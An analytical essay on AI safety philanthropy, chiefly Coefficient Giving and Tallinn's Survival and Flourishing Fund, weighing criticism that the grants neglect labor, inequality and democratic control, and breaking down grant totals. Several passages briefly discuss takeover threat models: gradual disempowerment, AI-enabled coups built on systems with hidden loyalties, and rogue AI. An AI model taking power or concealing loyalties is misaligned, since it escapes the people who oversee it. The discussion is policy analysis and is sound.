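He acknowledged that he and his advisers might be in an echo chamber. To test their views, his team sought out skeptics among AI and machine learning researchers they did not know well, requesting 35 conversations and getting 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been skeptical declined to talk. The conversations were a reasonable check on whether the technical danger was real, but checking the ranking of automation would have required talking to people who study labor markets.

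The donors' case also depends on who would suffer in a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters. They estimated that AI systems able to match top virologists on certain laboratory problems would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely in any given year by 2028. AI models reached some of those abilities within months. Such an epidemic would hit people without savings or a nearby hospital at least as hard as it hit billionaires. If so, the benefit to rich people is no reason to object to the work, just as few people object to vaccination because it helps the rich too. The argument shows that the poor have a stake in preventing disaster, but not that they would put it first or how people should share AI's gains if no disaster comes.

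The donors also argue that safety is a public good, like a flood wall, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A company that works out how to control a powerful system bears the entire cost, while its competitors and the public get much of the benefit, so the company will spend less than would be best for everyone. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* treats this as a market failure of the kind philanthropy should address. Tuna told Forbes India that competition makes the problem worse, because companies are under immense pressure to move fast and managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is a natural source of guardrails, since government moves more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves.

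The public-good argument fits some safety work better than other work. Companies have good reason to pay for research that makes a chatbot follow instructions, because customers want that. They have much less reason to pay for outside testers who might delay a launch, or for public data on how fast AI is improving, which Coefficient funds through the research group Epoch AI. A study of how to tax AI profits is also a public good, and no AI company is likely to commission it. The argument therefore supports grants beyond alignment research, including some that the critics want. It also raises an awkward question about the donors' own money because, as the technology news site The Next Web points out, the new AI philanthropy will come from the same handful of companies whether it arrives as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets.

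By contrast, unions, political parties, governments and older foundations already work on labor and inequality. A charity also could not replace a tax system. Moskovitz's personal fortune and the money in Good Ventures came to about $21 billion in late 2025. Divided equally among roughly 340 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $62 each. A modest change in tax law could redistribute more than $21 billion every year.

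But this is only an argument against charities paying for redistribution themselves. A donor who can't afford to replace the tax system can still pay people to campaign to change it, and a few million dollars a year pays for a lot of advocacy. Tuna and Moskovitz know this, because they have paid for campaigns on other economic questions.

### What the same donors fund outside AI

By late 2025 the couple had given away more than $4 billion, and the largest share had gone to global health. The Malaria Consortium had received $308 million, Evidence Action $206 million for deworming, clean water and other programs, and Helen Keller Intl $103 million, mostly for vitamin A supplements. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator,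 suggest that Coefficient's earlier funding for GiveWell's recommendations saved over 100,000 lives. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, $276 million with GiveWell for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Good Ventures paid $212 million of it.

Some of the couple's giving has been direct redistribution. GiveDirectly sends money to very poor households by mobile phone. Good Ventures had given it $12.6 million, according to Devex's *What a $25M grant will mean for cash transfers to the poor*, before adding $25 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy expected $16–19 million of the new grant to reach poor households as cash and most of the rest to pay for marketing to attract other donors. The next grants were smaller, at $9.75 million in January 2016 and $2.5 million a year later.

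Coefficient's current standard for health and wellbeing grants helps explain why bed nets get so much more money than cash transfers. Every dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If a dollar matters twice as much to a person with half the income, a dollar given to a Kenyan living on $500 a year does as much good as $100 given to the $50,000 earner, a tenth of what the standard requires. A dollar given to an American earning $25,000 does as much good as $2. A campaign to raise American wages could meet the standard only if each dollar it spent moved about $500 to workers at that income, even ignoring the cost to whoever paid. Donors who apply this arithmetic may neglect American inequality because they give so much weight to the world's poorest people, rather than because they want to protect the rich.

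The donors did once think a US economic campaign might be worth funding. From 2014 to 2021 they funded advocacy and research meant to get American policymakers to give more weight to unemployment and less to inflation, and later turned to Europe. Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy* reports 39 grants totaling over $26 million. One recipient was Fed Up, a campaign run by the Center for Popular Democracy, a network of community organizing groups. Fed Up wanted the Federal Reserve to support jobs with looser monetary policy, and wanted the public to have more say in choosing the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks.

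In 2016 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Fed Up with $1 million, plus up to $1 million to match other donors. It thought the grant was fairly unlikely to affect monetary policy but would probably have very large benefits if it did. It gave another $1.2 million in 2018 and $600,000 in 2019, and in 2020 it added $465,000 to build grassroots support for full employment. It also spent $300,000 to help launch Employ America, a group that campaigns for the same goal. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor unions, received $550,000. A $425,000 grant to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities was one of a series meant to build up progressive think tanks.

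These grants are strong evidence that Tuna and Moskovitz will pay for labor advocacy and public influence over a powerful technical institution. They are weaker evidence against Giridharadas's argument, because looser monetary policy tends to raise share prices and so probably cost a large Facebook shareholder very little. The program was also small, at under 1% of the couple's total giving, and its American part ended before ChatGPT appeared.

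Housing is a better counterexample. Coefficient was the first major funder of the YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement, which fights zoning rules that restrict new homes, and its grantees have since helped win major reforms in New York and California. More building can lower the value of existing homes in rich neighborhoods, so some well-off people stand to lose. Housing is also close to the subject that Callahan said a MarketWorld audience would not want to hear about. The couple's money also supported criminal justice reform, one of the areas Karnofsky oversaw at Open Philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization.

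### Are AI's gains a neglected problem?

The claim that plenty of people already work to reduce inequality is plausible for inequality in general, but much less so for AI's effects on it. A union with decades of experience in wage bargaining may have nobody on staff who can say how a government should replace income tax revenue if AI does much of the work. The best evidence of this gap comes from the donors' own advisers.

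In June 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $10–30 million for work on what transformative AI would mean for health and incomes, especially among the global poor. Its staff acknowledged that the vast majority of their work on health, science and growth had not focused on transformative AI. They wrote that explosive growth could make it technically possible to end global poverty quickly, but the distribution of the gains "would not be guaranteed". AI could also eliminate call centers and software outsourcing, which poor countries have used to get richer, and shrink the tax base that pays for their health systems.

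Their examples of possible grants include a research program on taxing consumption, digital services and capital in countries where taxes on labor bring in less, and a quarterly survey of jobs and pay in outsourcing and content moderation. A larger grant might place a team inside a government to redesign its cash transfers for an economy where many people lose work, or fund the design of an international institution to make sure AI's benefits reach the poor. These are redistribution projects, so listing them is evidence against the claim that the donors will always find a reason not to fund such work.

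But the sum is only 1–3% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety this year, and the three-part test makes the difference harder to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that work on who gains from AI has $30 million a year from all donors, and AI safety has $1 billion. If each doubling of either budget solves the same share of its problem, another $10 million would solve about 29 times as large a share of the first problem as of the second. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's initial $250 million for workers and the economy would reduce that ratio to about 3.5, but neglectedness would still favor the smaller field. The donors can still defend their priorities by arguing that catastrophe matters far more, but not by arguing that other people are already taking care of how AI's gains are distributed.

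AI safety is also less neglected than it was. In 2025 Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at about $9–15 billion, was roughly 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. If climate giving has stayed flat, Coefficient's planned AI spending for 2026 would alone bring the ratio down to 15 or less. If each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good, a dollar added to a $1 billion field does about a sixth as much as one added to a $168 million field, the amount Coefficient committed in 2024. Coefficient replies that the problem has become more urgent and the work easier. In his 2025 letter, Berger writes that better AI models have made experimental safety research more tractable, and that progress now depends more on money and talent than on finding useful lines of research.

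Karnofsky's weakest reason now is that automation would be gradual. Coefficient Giving is speeding up its grants because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and if it does, job losses could come quickly too. His second reason is much stronger, since even mass unemployment is less extreme than human extinction, and society can recover from it. But the donors seem to rely on the gains from AI spreading. When it announced the $1 billion for GiveWell, Coefficient wrote that safe transformative AI could make the world massively richer and so reduce the need for giving to poor countries. The need would fall only if the wealth reached those countries, and Coefficient's call for proposals a month earlier had treated that as an open question.

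### Objections to choosing causes this way

Some effective altruists object that the three criteria overlap in practice. If nobody has worked on a problem, it may still be large and the best solutions may still be available for that reason alone. A grantmaker can then count the same neglect three times. Filling in the equation carefully avoids this, but hardly anyone does so. The risk is greatest for obscure problems, as AI safety was in 2016.

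A more serious difficulty is how to value a change in power. Suppose warehouse workers win the right to veto software that sets their pace of work. A grantmaker can estimate the effect on injuries and wages, but the veto also gives workers influence over later decisions that nobody can predict. A grantmaker who counts only income and healthy years of life must either guess a value for that influence or leave it out. This is part of Crary's complaint that effective altruists take the existing economy for granted.

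Tuna answers that philanthropy should not restrict itself to what it can measure. She told Stanford PACS that it can support ideas that would not survive a traditional cost-benefit analysis, and that this means constantly making decisions she can't yet fully defend. The grants to Fed Up fit that description, and so does AI safety as a whole, because nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented. So the difficulty of measuring results can't explain why alignment research passes the test and worker power does not.

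The donors may, however, ask for different kinds of proof from applicants in different fields. In 2016 Karnofsky defended backing young fields based largely on a group's leadership and mission, without requiring immediate plans for impact. Applicants to the 2026 call on AI and poverty must show how their work would improve lives in measurable ways, and Coefficient is very unlikely to fund their research without a clear path to impact. The contrast is not complete, because a different team runs that call and it offers up to $10 million for new organizations. But a scholar who wanted five years to think about who should own AI systems would probably have found it easier to get funding under the approach donors used to build the AI safety field.

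A shortage of good applicants is not much of an excuse either. Coefficient has traditionally tried to equalize marginal returns, moving money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each. But Berger writes that for many of its best grants, staff had to recruit a founder or practically create an organization before there was anything to fund. Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient now looks for people to found AI safety organizations. It could do the same for labor and AI if it thought the cause important enough.

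The donors also fund crowded fields. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies have worked in global health at large scale for many years, but it is increasing its own spending there. Its guidance on choosing causes allows it to fund a problem that isn't neglected if the problem is important enough. This makes the framework more sensible, but less able to explain why donors leave out any particular cause. They fund malaria work even though others already do, so the presence of other funders can't be the full reason they spend so little on labor.

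The test does not fully determine which grants are funded. In 2025 Coefficient wrote that it could usually offer outside donors AI safety grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Part of the gap exists because many grantees want most of their money from other sources, and because a conservative policy group has more influence with conservative backers. Coefficient also wrote that Good Ventures sometimes declines opportunities its own advisers consider outstanding.

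## Other positions: inequality as a safety problem, and the complaint of too much regulation

The donors and most of their critics treat preventing catastrophe and reducing inequality as separate causes that compete for the same money. Some people who work on AI safety reject that separation. They think ordinary people could lose control of their future through lost jobs and weakened democracies as well as through an AI takeover, which would make the distribution of wealth and power a safety question too.

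### When institutions no longer need people

The best-known version of this view comes from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who published *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025. Most stories of AI catastrophe involve systems that seize power suddenly or plot against their makers. In this one, no AI system has to want power at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both need enough consent to avoid strikes and revolts.
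2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles, including making decisions, producing art and keeping others company.
3. Institutions that keep people in those roles fall behind competitors that replace them, so even leaders who would rather keep people come under pressure to replace them.
4. People then lose their hold on institutions. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies and polices the streets with drones has little to fear from a general strike.
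5. Each loss makes the others worse. People without wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government that doesn't need them has less reason to restore their income.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, summarizes the political end point in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) as an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens have no real way to take part.

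If the argument is right, a promise to share AI's gains later is worth little. A government might introduce a generous basic income while it still needs its citizens, and they might have no way to stop it from cutting the payments ten years later.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AI systems do earn something, governments can tax it at more than half and give the money to people. A reader's comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that companies still work for their shareholders, even though the reader has very little idea what the companies in his own portfolio are doing.

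This defends humanity as a whole but not most of its members. In a country of 100 people where ten own all the machines, everyone might have an income before automation and only the ten afterwards, but humans would receive 100% of the income in both cases. The notes' author accepts this, and finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people lose power while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs. The proposed tax also depends on the government still answering to its citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

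The notes are more convincing on whether the elite would lose power too. If engineers had solved alignment, the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and governments would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and it is hard to see why they would go on competing until they lost power themselves. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If that guess is roughly right, the most likely result of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is oligarchy, which many of the donors' critics already fear.

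The author also suggests leaving work on the problem until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and use AI to address it. Karnofsky gave a similar reason in 2016 for giving automation a lower priority than catastrophe. But by then people would already be losing the bargaining power they need to respond. For example, warehouse workers can threaten to strike while the company needs them, but not after robots have replaced them.

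Jedlička objects that the scenario has too little politics. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so society moves toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Serious conflict over AI could therefore break out before the most powerful systems exist. He may well be right, but somebody has to organize the opposition, so his objection is hardly a reason not to fund labor groups.

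### Oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion from the history of oil states. Rentier states live on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on their citizens' work, so their rulers gain little from schools or hospitals, and many oil states have neglected both. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to face the same incentives once most of their income comes from AI. Parents may still want human teachers, they write, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

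The essays quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that some autocrats, including Oman's, built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine think advanced AI would remove that threat, since rulers could detect nearly every plot and defeat an uprising with cheap drones.

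Drago and Laine see two better ways out. One is a government strong and honest enough to manage the resource for everybody, as in Norway, whose oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The other is an economy that depends on many kinds of human work. Both have to be in place early. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable bureaucracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

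That finding is more encouraging than the essays suggest, because most of the countries leading in AI, with the large exception of China, were democracies first. Drago and Laine answer that AI is worse than oil because it doesn't run out and can replace the soldiers and officials whom even an oil state needs. They say the curse will be taking hold when government revenue looks less like the average in rich countries, where corporate taxes brought in 11.5% in 2022, and more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This is a poor warning sign, because Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, is their own example of success.

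A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* at the forum LessWrong argued that Norway and Congo differ too much in other ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. Comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea is fairer, but that is still only two countries. The same commenter objected that the essays seem to assume AI could do every job yet not be dangerous. That is a good reason to worry about loss of control as well, but it doesn't remove the economic problem. Economists also disagree about how far automation would push wages down.

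*AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter in an AI newsletter, uses the same analogy to reach a milder conclusion, that AI should be made available to everyone. Wide access would help people start businesses and check what officials tell them. But it would not give them much bargaining power, since a translator who has lost her job to a translation model gains little from using it for free.

### Coups

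Forethought, a research group in Oxford, studies a faster route to the same kind of power. Its *AI-enabled coups* (2025) notes that anyone who wants to overthrow an elected government needs many soldiers and officials to obey, and some may refuse. AI could do their jobs without refusing. A head of state might fill the army with AI systems loyal only to him, an insider might build secret loyalties into systems that others deploy, or a few people at a company might keep the most powerful tools for hacking and planning to themselves. Forethought recommends rules against helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent bodies.

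Readers disagree about how this danger relates to rogue AI. One view is that a successful human coup would at least show that AI does what people tell it to. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* replies that the plotters would make a machine takeover easier, because they would have to trust AI to seize power with few people to control it. If so, preventing coups also reduces the risk of rogue AI, which has worried the donors from the start.

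The critics' more serious objection is that a defense against coups protects whatever distribution of power already exists. An AI company might buy up its rivals and half the country's newspapers without breaking a law, and audits for secret loyalties would find nothing wrong. The remedies are also close to existing safety research, since looking for a hidden loyalty in a model is much like looking for a hidden goal. A donor who takes concentration of power very seriously can therefore still fund mostly engineers.

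Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, comes closer to what the critics want. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political and economic dangers. He considers an unlikely but very bad future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, and he looks to competition policy for a remedy. Donors who fund work on pandemics also reason that an unlikely outcome can be bad enough to justify work on it, so they can hardly reject his argument for being speculative. Tallinn's fund already gives some money to work on these ideas through its Freedom and Fairness tracks.

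### Who gets to say what safety means

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting head of the White House science office, object to how AI safety researchers define their field. They published *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) in *Science* as governments were beginning to fund safety research. Britain had put £100 million into a new taskforce, and AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers.

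A sociotechnical approach studies a system together with the people and organizations that use it. Suppose a benefits office buys software that flags likely fraud. Engineers can measure how often it makes mistakes, but their tests won't show whether staff dare to overrule it or whether a wrongly accused family can appeal. Nor can the tests settle whether the office should look for fraud this way at all.

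Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineering in other industries has long taken such an approach. Tech Policy Press finds the same approach in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for independent audits and treated discrimination as a safety problem. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, focused instead on catastrophes that the largest models might cause.

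Lazar then helped organize a November 2023 meeting at Stanford to bring together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and transparency (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). He concluded, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, that deciding what "safe" should mean takes deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani added that outsiders need to see much more of how companies develop AI before anyone can say where the public should step in.

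*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges that disagreements over priorities have led to conflict between the groups, but finds that they largely want the same outcomes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that the field should include all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI and judge them on their merits. Work on bias, misinformation and privacy would then count as safety work.

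This would change any count of grants, but it might not change where the money goes. To compare all projects on their merits, Coefficient Giving would still need a way to rank them, and it would presumably use its current three criteria. A definition based on harm also leaves out part of the complaint about inequality. If AI doubles national income and the whole increase goes to shareholders, a cleaner whose pay stays the same has arguably not been harmed, but she has good reason to object.

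Including a wider range of experts also does not amount to democratic control. A safety team that hires sociologists will probably ask better questions about the benefits office, but the families the office serves will have no more say than before.

### The complaint that donors bought too much regulation

Some AI investors and US officials accuse the same donors of doing too much to restrain the industry. The most prominent is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), he accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

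Regulatory capture means that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. If a new law cost every AI developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a startup with $10 million would lose half its revenue. On this theory, a large company may welcome regulation because it hurts smaller competitors more.

A month later, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" bankrolled by donors such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology and has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors, puts the total at over $1 billion, and names Open Philanthropy as by far the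 largest donor. She calls the movement "top down", with no grassroots.

Open Philanthropy answered that leaders across the political spectrum accept that AI carries risks, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them and realize AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. He added that the support of some wealthy people is no argument against taking a risk seriously.

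Adelstein's observation counts against Sacks's claim, since a successful propaganda campaign about extinction should leave people worried about extinction. It isn't decisive, because concern about one danger might spill over into another, as it did slightly in one of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But Sacks's own evidence is a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, so this comparison alone can't show what effect the donors' money had.

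Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion total covers efforts to study existential risk as well as efforts to reduce it. It includes laboratory research that few voters have heard of, so it isn't a measure of spending on propaganda. Roytburg describes Open Philanthropy as one of the more technical funders, while other groups in the same movement push for heavy regulation or a pause.

The suspicion of a shared interest is better founded. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main vehicles for the industry's new philanthropy. If Anthropic's staff become large donors to groups that campaign for laws Anthropic supports, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the donors are acting from conscience or strategy. The same doubt applies to Sacks, who, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out, made much of his own fortune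 by investing in technology companies. Both camps have since taken the dispute into elections through super PACs.

The arguments for and against lighter rules can be judged without knowing who paid for them. One argument for lighter rules is that America must keep up with China, as Fortune (2026) reports. The donors' own advisers have also worried that strict rules might push development abroad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the other side, and told 60 Minutes that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves.

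### The four claims again

Most of these writers discussed research priorities or public opinion, not grant budgets, so some entries in this table are inferences from their arguments.

| Claim in the charge | Power as a safety question | Sociotechnical view | Overregulation complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI safety money goes to technical work | Takes no clear position | Accepts that technical work dominates the agenda | Rejects it, and sees a campaign for regulation |
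| Policy money goes to experts and not to the public | Takes no clear position | Partly accepts it, because engineers define the problem | Partly accepts it, because the movement is "top down" |
| Labor, inequality and democracy get little | Accepts that they get too little attention | Accepts that harms to people today get too little attention | Takes no clear position |
| Donors' interests or outlook are the cause | Does not depend on it | Does not depend on it | Accepts it, but for the opposite result |

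Sacks and Giridharadas would agree that rich donors shape public debate to suit themselves, but Sacks's complaint undermines Giridharadas's argument. If donors' money has produced laws that hurt AI companies, the donors have not limited themselves to changes that are harmless to the industry. Sacks can reply that the laws protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, and readers can check that claim against the text of each law. SB 1047, for example, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted nearly every startup.

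## Where the grant money goes

Coefficient Giving supplied most of the AI safety money that outsiders can trace in 2025, so any estimate of where the field's money goes depends mainly on its records. Manifund puts Coefficient's giving that year at $409 million. Seven other funders gave about $157 million, which makes Coefficient's share roughly 72%. The combined total is approximate because money that one funder gives another to distribute is counted twice. Under Manifund's estimates for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to 54%, even though Coefficient expects to more than double its giving.

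### What the public list leaves out

Manifund's $409 million figure comes from two lists of grants on Coefficient's website. The list for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund has 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025. The other list, for a fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general, has 43 grants worth $85.0 million, not all of which is for AI.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Coefficient's statement that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building. That is $26.7 million more than all the grants on the AI fund's list, including those for policy. Some of the difference may be in the catastrophic-risk fund, and some may not be public.

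The gap is much larger for 2026. Manifund found no entry for the $160 million grant to Resolution. It also found none for the more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be deceptive, or the $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These three grants total at least $240 million, while all 75 grants on the AI fund's list for 2026 so far total $240.6 million.

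If the missing grants are mostly technical, the public list overstates governance's share of funding. Suppose the AI fund's 2025 entries include $80 million for governance. That is 80 ÷ 324.3 = 25% of the listed total. But if Coefficient's $351 million contains no governance money, the actual share is 80 ÷ (351 + 80) = 19%. With $120 million for governance, the share would fall from 37% to 25%.

The published totals do put limits on the answer, as long as no governance grants are missing from the lists:

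- If the whole $351 million appears somewhere in the two funds, at most $58.3 million is left for governance, or 14% of the total.
- If none of it appears, and every listed grant is for governance, the share is 409.3 ÷ (409.3 + 351) = 54%.

The 54% figure is far too high, since many of the listed grants plainly pay for technical research or training. The true share is probably much closer to 14%, though it could be higher if Coefficient keeps some policy grants private. Manifund's author doesn't know how much Coefficient gives outside the public lists. A think tank that works with both political parties may have more reason than a laboratory to want its grant kept private.

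The yearly totals also depend on how grants are dated. In the two weeks before October 1, 2026, the catastrophic-risk fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff had moved grants to another year or category. BlueDot's $25.6 million counts as 2025 money but has to last three years, an average of about $8.5 million a year.

### Sorting the grants

Grants can be classified by what the recipient mainly produces with the money. Alignment research, model testing and computer security count as technical. Research, advice and lobbying aimed at officials count as governance, and training and fellowships count as field-building. Work meant to change public opinion counts as public advocacy. A grant counts as labor and distribution only if it concerns who earns or owns what, and as democratic control only if it would help give the public a binding say.

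Five of the biggest grants show how much the result depends on details. They are the grants to Resolution, Redwood and BlueDot, the $55 million that launched Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security, and the $30 million that went to OpenAI in 2017. Each result is a range because Open Philanthropy guessed that 35–90% of the OpenAI grant supported governance.

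| Category | All five grants ($340.6M) | Without CSET ($285.6M) | BlueDot split evenly between technical and governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 68–73% | 82–87% | 72–77% |
| Governance | 19–24% | 4–9% | 23–28% |
| Field-building | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Public advocacy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Labor and distribution | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Democratic control | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out CSET cuts the governance share by more than half. Critics who think CSET serves the national security establishment rather than AI safety have reason to exclude it, while the donors' defenders have reason to include it. The zeros at the bottom remain either way. But these are five very large grants from different years. A group that organizes workers or runs citizens' assemblies could hardly spend $50 million, so the absence of such groups here is weak evidence about who receives the smaller grants.

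The charge's first claim, that most AI safety money goes to technical work, also depends on how field-building is counted. Half of the $566 million that Manifund could trace in 2025 is $283 million. If that total includes all of Coefficient's $351 million, Coefficient's technical and security grants would have to exceed $283 million to make up most of the field's money, which leaves less than $68 million for field-building. BlueDot alone would account for $25.6 million of that, and MATS also gets Coefficient money. Technical grants from other funders, such as Schmidt Sciences' $10 million, would raise the technical share a little.

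The claim is well supported if "technical" includes training people for technical jobs, but uncertain if it means only research. Most of the missing 2026 money is for research, so the claim should be easier to defend for this year. Resolution and Redwood will get at least $230 million from two grants, more than all the funders except Coefficient gave in 2025.

### What the $336 million counts

Loi and colleagues treat the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had spent by 2023 as alignment funding. That figure roughly matches its total funding in the category of risks from advanced AI, which included think tanks and training as well as research.

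If so, the $336 million includes the grants to CSET and OpenAI. Subtracting $55 million for CSET and $10.5 million for the smallest plausible governance share of the OpenAI grant leaves at most $270.5 million for alignment, about 80% of the total. The actual alignment figure must be lower, since Open Philanthropy had already made or helped with 37 governance grants by the end of 2020 and also paid for fellowships. The $336 million is a fair measure of how much the donors cared about AI risk in general, but it can't show that they preferred technical answers to political ones, because it includes both.

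### Tallinn's fund spends its money differently

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes what it recommends for each recipient, so its funding is much easier to check. It is also much smaller, with $35 million in 2025, about 6% of the money Manifund could trace.

The forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that $29.4 million of the $34.2 million in SFF's 2025 round, or 86%, went to AI. It classifies organizations by their work over the past two years, because many had recently switched to AI. For organizations that did several things, it gives a minimum and a maximum, which put the AI share between 82% and 89%. Biology got about $2.6 million.

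The 20 largest recommendations in SFF's 2025 list total $20.1 million, well over half of the round. Three went to biology groups. The other 17, worth $17.1 million, break down as follows under the same rule.

| Category | Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | AI Futures Project, RAND, Foundation for American Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Metaculus, Oxford China Policy Lab | $6.8M | 40% |
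| Public advocacy | AI Policy Institute, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), CivAI | $3.8M | 22% |
| Technical | Palisade Research, FAR AI, ACS Research, Eisenstat Research Program | $3.4M | 20% |
| Field-building | Lightcone Infrastructure, PIBBSS, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $3.1M | 18% |
| Labor and distribution | none | $0 | 0% |
| Democratic control | none | $0 | 0% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The AI Futures Project and Metaculus make forecasts that officials and others use. MIRI spent most of its history on mathematical research but now campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Counting MIRI and all field-building money as technical would raise the technical share only to 47%, so no reasonable sorting of these 17 grants makes technical work the majority.

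These grants fit Tallinn's published priorities. They also bear on Giridharadas's argument, because Tallinn has money at stake. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and was one of SFF's evaluators in 2026, describes him in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) as one of the largest shareholders of Anthropic. If MIRI got the halt it wants, Anthropic's shares would presumably lose much of their value. A donor guided by his own wealth should avoid a grant like MIRI's, although $1.6 million is small compared with Tallinn's stake in Anthropic.

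### Freedom and fairness

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added the Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024, each with its own evaluators. The names suggest that the tracks offer some of what critics want. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes a fair society as one where "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances", and a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without arbitrary interference from those in power. SFF set up the tracks because it thinks the left and right each champion one of these values, so seeking consensus can neglect both.

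For 2026, SFF asked fairness applicants how AI could "empower the disempowered", and freedom applicants how to avoid concentrations of authority. Shapira's more specific goals for fairness are access to AI for the global majority, resistance to monopolies and a wider range of people in AI governance. The goals for freedom are free speech, privacy, private property and self-government for small territories. Resisting monopolies is close to predistribution, but the list doesn't include wages, unions or taxes. A strong defender of private property might well oppose a public stake in AI companies.

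The 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of it and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

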